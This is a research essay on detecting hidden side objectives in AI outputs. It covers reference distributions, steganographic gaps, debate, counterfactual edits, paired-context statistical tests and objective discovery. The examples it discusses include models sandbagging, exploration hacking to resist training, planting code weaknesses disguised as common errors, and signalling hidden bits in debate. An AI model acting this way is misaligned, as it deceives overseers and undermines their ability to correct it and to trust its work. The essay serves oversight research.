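If *Q* were a distribution that people had good reason to trust, staying close to it would be reassuring. This suggests a comparative definition. Let ρ be a *reference distribution*, the spread of answers one would expect from a source with no side objective, and let *S* be a class of candidate functions with values from 0 to 1. A side objective is present in an agent π to the degree

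Δ(π) = max over *s* in *S* of (average of *s* under π − average of *s* under ρ).

If the Monday model always picks a favourable experiment and the reference does so half the time, Δ is at least 0.5. Nobody has to name *s* in advance, because the maximum runs over the whole class.

The class cannot contain every function, however. An agent might always return the first of the 1,024 good answers in alphabetical order. One possible *s* is 1 for the answers this agent returns and 0 for all others. The agent averages 1 on this function and a uniform reference averages 1/1,024, so Δ is 0.999. A harmless tie-breaking rule would then count as an almost perfect side objective.

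MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, meet the same difficulty with a related measure. They measure how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues some goal than by assuming that it chooses uniformly at random. A mouse that can go either of two ways and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. If the goal is unknown, they use whichever goal in a chosen class predicts the choices best. If that class is rich enough, every agent that never varies its actions gets the maximum score, because taking those actions can itself count as its goal. The measure would therefore reveal little if applied to the text that a language model writes. They suggest defining goals over the consequences of actions instead, or penalising complicated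 goals.

Defining goals over consequences can still give misleading results. In one experiment, an agent moves around a small grid, and the target grows from one square to as many as four. The best agents head for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts their behaviour well, and the score for unknown goals stays high. An overseer could similarly attribute a narrower goal to a model that simply gives the acceptable answer that is quickest to reach.

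A sensible class for the Monday team would contain simple functions that apply the same way every week, such as which monitor the experiment favours, how much computing time it needs or whose earlier work it cites. The team would then miss any side objective outside the class. With a broader class, it would miss fewer side objectives but find more harmless regularities.

### Three references that disagree

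The reference could be a uniform distribution over the good answers, the answers that skilled people would give, or the *base model*, which is the language model after it has learned to predict text but before any further training. Different references can lead to different verdicts.

Suppose a Monday model picks a favourable experiment 70% of the time. Picking uniformly at random from the six candidates would give a favourable one 50% of the time. The base model picks one 80% of the time because it was trained on many papers reporting successes and few reporting failures. Experienced researchers pick one only 30% of the time because they distrust cheap monitors and like to test them on hard material.

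| Reference | Favourable picks expected in 40 weeks | The model's 28 favourable picks, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the good answers | 20 | 8 too many |
| Base model | 32 | 4 too few |
| Human researchers | 12 | 16 too many |

The model has a slight bias against the cheap monitor when the base model is the baseline, but a strong bias in favour of it when the researchers are the baseline.

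The uniform reference depends on what counts as a separate answer, although it seems the most neutral choice. Suppose 960 of 1,024 acceptable programs use one software library and differ only in wording, while the other 64 use a second library. A uniform pick among the programs uses the first library 94% of the time, but a uniform pick between the libraries uses it 50% of the time. The reference also changes with ε. In the bit-counting example, a uniform pick never gives a lower-scoring answer at ε = 0, but gives one 97% of the time at ε = 0.01. If the harmful answers are mostly lower-scoring ones, a more tolerant overseer gets a more harmful reference.

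A base model is easy to sample from, but it can have preferences of its own. If one of them remains after training, the trained model shares it with the base model, so it adds nothing to Δ. In the discussion beneath *Unexploitable search*, a commenter worries that a base model might itself be scheming, or might be much less capable than people, and prefers to compare the system with a faithful imitation of human work. Pfau replies that this would hold the system to roughly human ability and require a fresh supply of human answers, which he doesn't want to assume for advanced AI research. Human answers seem the best standard where capable people can still do the task, since an unusual choice then stands out. They are of little use when no person would have found the good answers.

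In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that any standard of innocent reasoning used to define hidden messages in a language model's reasoning is circular, because collecting innocent examples requires already being able to tell which reasoning hides a message. Ordinary reasoning also varies between models, so a standard taken from one may not suit another.

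Their alternative compares two readers instead of two sources of text. The *receiver* knows the code, and the *sentinel* has similar abilities but doesn't. The *steganographic gap* is how much the text improves the receiver's performance on some task, minus how much it improves the sentinel's. Suppose both pass 40% of a set of programming tests without the text. With it, the receiver passes 70% and the sentinel 50%. The gap is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, so two thirds of the useful information was available only to the receiver. In controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding.

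This avoids having to choose a reference distribution, although the result depends on the task and on how capable the sentinel is. It works for the information-channel definition because a message is useful only to someone who can read it. It does not work for the secret-reward definition, which requires no reader. The Monday model's recommendations lead to favourable experiments whoever reads them, so the gap is zero and the comparison with a reference is still necessary.

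### How strict to be

An overseer also has to decide how much of a side objective to tolerate. In the same discussion, Pfau ranks three requirements from weakest to strongest.

The weakest requirement is that the model must not collapse onto a few answers. For research advice, it should have some chance of proposing almost any experiment that a reasonable starting point would lead to. Variety alone gives little protection against a slant. A Monday model that picks a favourable candidate 95% of the time can still meet the requirement, because each of the three unfavourable candidates has a chance of nearly 2%.

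The middle requirement is that the answers have no common direction, so that the model cannot easily make them all serve the same side objective. Suppose it writes 200 programs and leaves a security weakness in every one, but spreads the weaknesses evenly over ten kinds, each useful for a different attack. Any one attack can then use only 20 of the programs. If an attack needs 50, the model has met the requirement in substance, even though all 200 programs are flawed.

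This has to hold for the answers taken together. Suppose the Monday model tosses a fair coin before the first week to decide which monitor to favour for all forty weeks. Each week's recommendation, taken alone, has a 50% chance of being favourable, the same as a uniform pick, so comparing the weeks one at a time gives Δ = 0. But with a separate random pick each week, the chance that all forty favour the same monitor is about one in 550 billion. The functions in *S* therefore need to apply to whole sequences of answers as well as to single ones.

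The strongest requirement is a low total probability of harmful answers, whatever aim they serve. The 200 flawed programs clearly fail it. It is the right requirement for high-stakes work. The ranking isn't strict, because this requirement is absolute while the others concern the spread of the answers. A model that always returned the same harmless program would meet the strongest requirement and fail the weakest.

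Pfau expects that a suitable method could prevent collapse and a common direction without too much difficulty, because an answer that served many hidden aims at once would be hard to construct or would look bad enough for ordinary checks to reject it. He doubts that the same approach can make harmful answers rare overall, at least for deliberate weaknesses in code. A method for randomising the choices could therefore work in a low-stakes setting and still be unsafe in a high-stakes one.

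### Honesty without correctness

UK AISI proposes a definition of honesty that also avoids naming what a system might be hiding. It builds on *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). In this kind of debate, one AI system, the prover, breaks a question into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The paper proves that with suitable training the prover gives correct answers on nearly all questions. (A version from July 2026 repairs an error in the original theorem.) The proof requires that the prover can answer all the smaller claims, and that small changes in their probabilities cannot overturn the conclusion. Many real questions meet neither condition, and for those UK AISI would like a weaker guarantee, that the system gives its genuine best guess.

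Its first attempt at a definition uses *circuits*, which are fixed arrangements of simple computing steps. Let 𝒜 be a set of strategies available to the AI system. An 𝒜-circuit may consult a strategy from 𝒜 at any step, and it is small if it has few steps. A procedure *M* is honest if no small 𝒜-circuit can tell its correct runs from its incorrect ones better than chance by more than a fixed multiple of ε.

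For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Somebody writes a short program that takes one correct and one incorrect answer, asks the model a few follow-up questions and guesses which answer is wrong. If the program is right 75% of the time, the model could have detected many of its mistakes with little extra work but gave the wrong answers anyway. If no such program is right more than 51% of the time, the model had no easy way to detect its mistakes.

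The definition can also expose a falsehood when nobody can find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debater who claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. There is no known efficient way to find the interval that does. But a small circuit can run a quick standard test that shows the number isn't prime, so a system that regularly made such claims would not count as honest.

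The definition doesn't cover the choice among correct answers. It compares correct runs with incorrect ones, and a system that is always correct has no incorrect runs to compare. The Monday model would therefore pass in all forty weeks.

One could adapt the definition to ask whether a small 𝒜-circuit can tell the system's answers from answers drawn from a reference distribution. This is the comparative definition with small circuits as the class *S*. It would exclude a function that lists thousands of the model's past answers, because the list would not fit into a small circuit. It would not exclude the alphabetical rule, which is easy to compute, and it could miss a message the model had hidden with a one-way function. The overseer would still have to choose a reference, and for the model that picks a favourable experiment 70% of the time, the reference determines even which monitor the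 model appears to favour.

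## Judging one answer: error, withheld effort or hidden purpose

A reference distribution describes many answers, but an overseer usually has to accept or reject them one at a time. An answer may have a feature that looks wrong, such as an unsafe setting in a program or a research plan's failure to address an obvious problem. A good first step is to change only that feature and score the answer again.

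### Change one feature and score again

Let *y* be the original answer to a request *x*, *y′* the edited version and *r* the visible reward. The overseer computes

δ = *r*(*x*, *y′*) − *r*(*x*, *y*)

and compares it with ε, the small amount within which a feature counts as a free choice.

| Effect of the edit | What the original feature was |
|---|---|
| Reward rises by more than ε | An error or withheld effort |
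| Reward changes by ε or less | A free choice |
| Reward falls by more than ε | Something the proxy rewards |

If a feature of the answer lowers the visible reward, training already works against it. If the feature raises the reward, training encourages it, so the developers should fix the reward before they suspect the model. If the feature doesn't affect the reward, a side objective could have produced it, but so could habit or chance, and developers can't tell which from the reward alone.

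The edit must remove only the weakness. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a JavaScript function that stores user-supplied values in the header of a web response. Qwen3-Coder-30B's first version did not check the values for line breaks, which lets an attacker insert extra header lines. Its second version, written with the help of security notes, rejected line breaks but also accepted only a single language code, so it refused legitimate lists of languages and failed the functional tests. An overseer who used that version as the edit would wrongly conclude that the tests rewarded the weakness. A third version rejected only the line breaks and passed both the functional and the security tests.

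### A program with a weak default

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 coding tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe only what the software should do, and hidden tests check function and security separately. In one task, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports archives written in YAML, a text format for structured data. Its 207-line program read each archive entry with the YAML library's default loader, which creates whatever type of object the uploaded file names. An attacker can exploit this. The program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests.

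The obvious edit is to replace the default loader with the library's safe one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both used the safe loader on this task and passed every test, so the edited program would very probably pass too. If the visible reward counts only the functional tests, the score is 14 out of 14 before and after the edit, and the default loader was a free choice. If the reward also counts the security tests, the edit raises the score from 14 out of 18 to 18 out of 18, and the default loader was an error or withheld effort. An overseer can therefore turn a free choice into an error by adding a test, but only for a weakness that somebody thought to test.

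Sometimes a proxy rewards the weakness itself. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reran tasks from BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. Given a list of security requirements, the model wrote one program that required passwords of at least eight characters. The program failed the functional test because the test used the password "pass1". Training on that test would teach a model to write programs that accept weak passwords, even without any side objective.

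If the edit raises the reward, the overseer still has to find out whether the model could have done better. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) suggests two signs of an unused ability: the model succeeds when the request is reworded slightly, or after a small change to its weights. Rewording is easy to try. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one added sentence asking for secure code. The table, calculated from their results, gives the share of working programs that failed the security tests.

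| Model | Insecure, original request | Insecure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 75% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 73% |

GPT-5.6-Sol could evidently have avoided many of its original weaknesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved, which points to a lack of skill. Sandbagging has to be deliberate, so an unused ability alone doesn't establish it. Kimi-K3 tended to treat the functional description as complete and left out any defence the description didn't mention. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes skipped the repair on the grounds that the test was too strict. In a single transcript, this could look like sabotage, but a narrow reading of the task explains it just as well.

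### Why one insecure program proves little

Wu and colleagues tested six models. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and were secure. These rates are probably worse than in everyday programming, because every task comes from a place where a real project had a vulnerability, and the selection favoured difficult tasks.

Other benchmarks give lower rates. On CWEval, a set of 119 mostly short tasks, Al Mamun and Uddin found that 29.2% of the working programs from four open-weight models were insecure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better on CWEval with a system that looks up known weaknesses and tests for them, and 92.1% of its programs were both functional and secure. In the BaxBench rerun, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure code 61% of the time without a security reminder, compared with a published figure of 56%, though the sample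 was small.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model plants weaknesses, and that such a model would plant one in every program. The overseer then finds one working but insecure program. If honest models leave a weakness in 75% of working programs, the probability of a hidden purpose rises from 1% to only 1.3%. If they leave one in 29%, it rises to about 3%. If they leave one in only 2%, it rises to 34%, which would justify a serious investigation.

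Whether a weakness in code suggests intent depends on how often models leave that particular kind by mistake. Wu and colleagues found that the models they tested produced working, secure code on 34.3% of the tasks about memory safety, but on only 0.7% of those about exposing information. A program that reveals too much data is therefore almost no evidence of intent. A model with the hidden objective of planting weaknesses could disguise them as errors by choosing the kinds that honest models usually leave.

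Repeating the request doesn't show why an answer is flawed either. All five of Qwen3-Coder-30B's attempts at the header function had the same flaw, but a model can repeat a flaw for ordinary reasons. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability.

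### Advice that leaves out a flaw

Suppose the team in the Monday example asks what to do next, and hasn't noticed that all its test transcripts come from one AI model. Results from these transcripts may not hold for other models. The adviser knows this and recommends a sound experiment, but doesn't mention the problem.

The edit adds a sentence that names the flaw. If the reviewers then raise the mark from nine to ten, the omission was an error or withheld effort. If the mark stays at nine because the marking scheme covers only the recommended experiment, the omission was a free choice. If the mark falls to eight because the reviewers dislike criticism of their own work, the proxy rewards leaving the flaw out.

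This helps resolve the dispute in the comments on *Unexploitable search* over whether such an omission is sandbagging. Pfau and Irving distinguish it from sandbagging in a footnote, because sandbagging usually means falling short on a well-defined reward and the reward here is still high. The commenter who disagreed had in mind a reward that compares two answers, which developers can build into training. The omission is therefore sandbagging if the reward compares answers, but if it scores each answer alone, the model is free to choose either. The commenter's argument is stronger in practice, because a developer who can compare answers has every reason to do so.

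A reply defending the post names two exceptions. The first is that a model might easily find a harmful answer even when the harm is very hard to explain convincingly in terms a human would recognise. For instance, it might predict from wide experience that a certain dataset gives misleading results, but have no argument that the team could check. Adding "this dataset is misleading" to the advice would then not raise the mark.

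The second is the earlier example of a harmful plan spread over many steps, where editing one step would leave its score unchanged. The commenter accepted that research sabotage need not be sandbagging, but maintained that the original example was.

Omissions are also harder to test in practice because, unlike the unsafe loader, they leave nothing in the text to question or edit. The team can't write the improved advice until it notices what is missing.

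### Training a critic to find the flaw

Another model may be able to supply the missing sentence. Developers can train a *critic*, a model that earns reward for pointing out flaws that a judge accepts. When the critic's objection succeeds, the answering model loses reward for a flaw that previously went unpenalised. In *debate*, two models argue against each other and the judge decides which is right.

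A second model often has knowledge that the first did not use. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the best single model, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of the six models did so for 198. No model did so for the other 252, so a critic drawn from the same group might well miss the weaknesses in those answers too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a debate over a large code change could go. The critic objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function and defends the result. The critic then disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library. The judge only has to check which version is installed, without needing to understand the whole change.

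The judge must therefore be able to recognise the flaw at the end of such an exchange, but need not be able to find it. The judge must also uphold real objections more often than invented ones. Suppose a judge upholds 70% of objections to flawed programs and 40% of objections to sound ones. Removing a flaw then lowers the author's chance of losing by 30 percentage points, so training favours careful work. If the judge upholds 55% in both cases, the author gains nothing by removing the flaw. The commenter beneath *Unexploitable search* adds that the difference must persist after the answering model has learned to avoid anything that looks suspicious and only subtle flaws remain.

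### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller claims so that neither side can find the false one, as in the earlier example of the number that is not prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and designed prover-estimator debate to deal with it.

The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one claim for closer examination and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true, and the prover has no profitable bet on any of them, because 90% is the best estimate either side can make. The process repeats on the chosen claim until it reaches one simple enough for a human to judge.

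The guarantee has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a positive payoff against any estimator. *Soundness* means that an estimator with somewhat more computation than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average payoff low, even when the argument is obfuscated. Together they imply that if the prover chooses its best strategy against an estimator that will respond as well as it can, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, or more than 95% when ε is 1%.

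This depends on the two assumptions mentioned earlier, that the prover can answer every smaller claim and that the argument is *stable*. The number ρ measures stability. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most *e* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ*e*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is picked at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 claims that fails if any one of them fails has a ρ of 100.

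A higher ρ reduces the honest prover's guaranteed payoff, which is only 1/ρ^(*d*+1) with *d* levels of smaller claims. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1, and real training might not detect an advantage that small. The estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims at each level. When every available argument is unstable, the method rejects true conclusions along with false ones, which is safe but makes it less useful.

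### Debate in practice

Experiments with debate have given mixed results, but two papers favour it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a weaker judge scored a stronger model's answers better with a critic's help than with a single adviser's or from the answer alone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI judge that stayed fixed during training supplied the rewards, and debate led to less reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developers did not intend) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

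The findings in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) are less encouraging for automated oversight. The paper also cites an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. A weak AI judge may therefore be good enough to improve a model on average over a long training run but still be a poor choice for deciding one disputed answer, for which a human judge currently looks safer.

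### Critics that avoid the flaw

Training can reinforce only the criticisms that a critic sometimes makes. Jang and colleagues define *exploration hacking* as a model strategically altering its exploration during RL (the range of answers it tries) to influence the outcome of training. Suppose a critic writes 100,000 critiques in a training run. If it names a certain kind of flaw once in 1,000 critiques, training has about 100 chances to reward it. If it avoids the subject so consistently that it names the flaw only once in ten million critiques, it has a 99% chance of never naming it during the run. The overseer then never sees the edited answer that would have scored higher, so withheld effort looks like a free choice.

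This matters most when the critic shares the aims of the model it criticises, for instance because it is a copy of that model. The commenter claimed only that debate turns a hidden flaw into an exploration hacking problem, and only if a human could recognise the flaw once someone pointed it out.

Exploration hacking does not always make a model look incompetent. Jang and colleagues distinguish three cases: the reward stays flat, rises but stops well short of what the model could achieve, or ends up about as high as it could be. In the third case, developers can't detect the problem from the reward curve, because the model finds high-scoring answers that suit its own preferences and avoids the high-scoring answers the developers wanted.

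Jang and colleagues tested whether such resistance is possible by training models to underperform on chosen tasks. Some of these models then resisted further RL meant to bring out the ability, while still doing well on related tasks. Other models could detect the resistant ones from their outputs, and training on examples of good answers soon restored the ability. Detection and restoration may both be harder with a more capable model, which might not reason openly about underperforming as these models did. Current frontier models can also reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they have enough information about their training, but Jang and colleagues found them much less likely to act on that reasoning.

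Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* proposes training several different models together and adding examples of human work. To keep sandbagging, all the models would have to avoid exactly the same answers. If one model gave a better answer by mistake, training would reward it, and the models would have to settle on a new set of answers to avoid without making further mistakes. This seems hard for models that can't communicate, but easier for near-identical copies. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, such training should work easily in some domains, but there is little hope of preventing sandbagging in others.

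### Winning honestly with a second aim

Even when a debate reaches the right verdict, the debaters can choose which evidence to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can prove this with true evidence and still select evidence that also suggests maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked the judge to consider.

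Their mathematical version uses an earlier form of debate in which one side reports a probability at each of *T* rounds and the other may challenge it. A debater can signal a secret bit, say "neglect" or "no neglect", by shifting every report up or down by a small amount Δ. This hardly affects the debater's chance of winning if Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is a constant of at least 150 that depends on how sensitive the computation is to errors. But the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until it levels off. With *d* = 150, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, and the debater needs about 5.8 million rounds, ignoring constant factors, to reveal a substantial part of the bit.

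Holland and colleagues propose that the other side should also be able to challenge the average error over the last *W* rounds. This catches a steady push of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, so a window of 256 rounds catches a push of 1/(16*d*). An honest debater still wins at least 60% of debates with a true claim, while one who pushes that hard wins at most 1 in 150. A longer window takes the judge more work to check, and the proof covers only a steady push in one direction. No single report would have exposed the debater, because correcting any one of them by 1/2,400 leaves the chance of winning almost unchanged.

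## Testing many answers together

A slant that is too small or too well justified to notice in one answer can still show up across several hundred. To recognise it, an overseer has to know how often a feature ought to occur, and the possible reference distributions give different rates. The overseer can avoid this problem by giving the model the same tasks in two contexts that differ only in something irrelevant and checking whether its answers differ.

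### Changing something that should not matter

To test whether a coding model treats all customers equally, an overseer could send it several hundred programming tasks twice, once "for a bank in Norway" and once "for a bank in Peru". The security requirements are the same, so a model that treats the banks equally should leave weaknesses at the same rate in both sets, apart from chance. If 20% of the Norwegian programs have a weakness and 27% of the Peruvian ones do, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the country has influenced the code. The overseer can also compare harmless choices that the tasks leave open, such as which software library each program uses.

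The Monday team could vary which monitor it describes as cheap. Suppose three of the six candidate experiments would make monitor A look good and three would make it look bad. In half of the requests, the team describes A as a cheap replacement for B. In the other half, it describes A as the expensive monitor that B might replace. A model with the objective of getting the company to adopt the cheap monitor would pick experiments that make A look good in the first half and bad in the second. A model that just favours experiments with positive results would pick the ones that make A look good in both halves.

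The test can therefore distinguish an aim from a habit, which was not possible using the forty original recommendations. But the model with the habit shows no shift, because comparing a model with itself reveals only preferences that depend on the context.

### How many answers it takes

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true rates of some feature in the two contexts. The number of answers needed in each group is approximately

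*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)²·[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The number *z*₁ depends on how often the overseer will accept a false alarm, and *z*₂ on how often the test should detect a real difference. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm (5% significance), which gives *z*₁ = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detection (80% power), which gives *z*₂ = 0.84. For rates of 20% and 27%, the term in square brackets is 0.357 and the squared difference is 0.0049, so *n* is about 570.

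This assumes that the overseer knew beforehand which feature to count. Someone who counts 1,000 features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect 50 false alarms from a model with no slant. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. With 1,000 tests, *z*₁ rises to 4.06 and *n* to about 1,750.

| Rates to tell apart | One feature | 1,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
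|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 95% | 12 | 35 | 58 |
| 20% and 27% | 570 | 1,750 | 2,900 |
| 20% and 21% | 25,600 | 78,000 | 129,000 |

(The figures are answers per group, and those in the first row are rough because the formula is less accurate for small groups.)

An overseer who doesn't know which feature to suspect can test a million features with only five times as many answers as one feature requires. Detecting a difference of one point instead of seven takes 45 times as many. An optimiser can therefore hide its slant better by keeping it small than by choosing an obscure feature, provided that feature is on the overseer's list.

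The saving applies to features but not to contexts. The overseer can count all 1,000 features in the same 3,500 answers, but an overseer who doesn't know which kinds of customer a model might treat badly has to collect a new group of answers for each kind. With 1,000 kinds and 1,750 answers for each, that comes to 1.75 million answers.

The overseer can also compare the answers without a list of features, by training a second model on half of them to guess which context each came from and testing it on the other half. If the model is right significantly more than half the time, the answers differ between contexts in some way. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and about 780 unseen answers are enough to tell 55% accuracy from 50%. But the second model will also use harmless clues, such as a code comment that names the country.

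### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive wording

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. CrowdStrike is an American security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in finding risks in coding tools. It ran the open version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, or 250 per description.

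With no description of the customer, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike reports in relative terms as almost 50%.

Some of that increase may come from the industrial control system, which the description added along with Tibet. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Washington Post report on the same research, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control code with no political wording. If the figures are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points. The rate was 42.1% for a control system run by the Islamic State.

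With 250 independent answers per group, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 19% and 27.2% about 3% of the time. That would be fair evidence against one wording chosen beforehand, but 120 comparisons would produce three or four such gaps by chance. Reliably detecting an 8.2-point increase among 120 wordings would take about 1,000 answers per wording. Chance would produce the smaller gap between 22.8% and 27.2% about one time in four. The Islamic State result is much stronger, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 comparisons. However, DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, so the remaining programs may not be typical.

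CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. Each of these presumably appears in several of the 121 descriptions, so CrowdStrike may have pooled more than 250 answers for each. Using the same 50 tasks throughout also makes increases easier to detect, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. But answers to 50 tasks sent five times each are weaker evidence about programming in general than answers to 250 different tasks would be.

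An AI judge scored the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. If the judge makes mistakes equally often in both groups, its mistakes make a real difference between the groups look smaller but do not create a false one.

Even a real shift might not be intended to harm anyone. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training to follow the Chinese government's line gave the model negative associations with the groups' names, and that these affected its code. Tom's Hardware says there is probably more good training material from American programmers than from Tibetan ones, but also mentions deliberate sabotage as a possibility.

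Context can change the security of code in more ordinary ways too. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.4 wrote code to read images after seeing other files from the same project. When it saw any of four selections of files that lacked a certain safety check, in every run it wrote code that passed all the functional tests but that an attacker could exploit with an image of zero width. When it saw a fifth selection that contained the check, it copied the check and its code was secure every time.

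CrowdStrike also scored the code for security rather than for whether it worked. In one example, the payment code for a financial institution in Tibet contained secret values and was not valid PHP. An ordinary functional test would have rejected that program, so it is an error or withheld effort rather than a free choice. The test therefore shows that irrelevant wording may affect code quality, but not that DeepSeek-R1 hides weaknesses in working code.

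*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) later tested a related question and found no clear effect. It gave several models, including DeepSeek-R1, nine programming tasks worded for eight critical industries. It is not a replication, because its prompts name industries rather than political groups, and DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43% of them.

Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from industry prompts, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.24). The industry prompts also changed the inputs or other interface details in six of the nine tasks. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran changed only the terminology, the rate was 13.2%. When they used online shopping and online education, which are not critical industries, the rate was 10.5%. So the small drop probably had nothing to do with critical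 infrastructure.

The neutral group had only 235 programs, so the comparison could reliably detect a shift of about seven points but not one of three or four. The scanners also missed real weaknesses in 24 of 90 programs that people checked by hand.

### Recovering objectives from behaviour

In each of these tests, somebody had to think of the feature or the context. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that automates part of that work. It takes a reward and several versions of a model saved during training on that reward, and describes in plain language what the reward encouraged. The result might be "longer answers, weight 0.27; more specific advice, weight 0.35".

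The algorithm greedily adds one objective at a time. It first looks for requests where the objectives found so far predict the reward badly. A language model then reads how the answers to those requests changed during training and proposes descriptions of the trend. The algorithm keeps the proposal that most reduces the remaining error, if it passes two checks. Several AI judges must be able to score answers consistently from the description alone, and the average score must follow a simple curve during training, such as a straight line or a rise that levels off. The algorithm repeats these steps until it has a set number of objectives.

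Chen and colleagues report that Obj-Disco consistently captures more than 90% of the reward behaviour. They measure this by training a new model on the discovered objectives alone and scoring it with the original reward. If a model trained on the original reward averages 10 points and the new one averages 9.2, the result is 92%. The two models may still behave differently in other respects. When people were asked which of four models gave the answer most like the original model's, they chose the Obj-Disco model 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the best alternative method and 21% for a model without the training.

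The remaining few per cent can include a misaligned objective, as one case study shows. Chen and colleagues trained a model on an openly available reward for helpfulness, which also encouraged "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". In the example they print, this objective had a weight of only 0.08, so a list that left it out might still have reproduced most of the reward. Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective of some kind in 58.8% of 34 trials. That is far better than the 0% for asking a language model to read a sample of the answers, but Obj-Disco still found none in about four trials in ten.

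The two checks also miss some incentives. AI judges can't score a hidden message they can't read, and a behaviour that appears suddenly late in training may not fit any of the permitted curves.

A side objective that works only through free choices is even harder for this method to find, because it explains none of the reward and so leaves no error for the algorithm to analyse. Obj-Disco could reproduce 100% of the Monday model's reward without identifying the cheap monitor. It works well for finding what a proxy rewards by mistake, as when reviewers prefer optimistic proposals without realising it, but it was not designed to find preferences that the proxy ignores.

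### When the answers are training data

Sometimes the harm from a set of answers appears only after another model has trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data.

In the standard experiment, researchers tell a model in its standing instructions that it loves cats. They ask this model, the *teacher*, to continue lists of random numbers, and keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then train a *student*, a copy of the original model without the instructions, on those answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is often "cat".

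A model writing a list of random numbers can choose almost freely, because nearly any next number is acceptable. Later work traced much of the signal to the few positions where teacher models with different preferences would write different digits. Each list passes the filter, and it takes the combined effect of thousands of lists to promote the teacher's preference.

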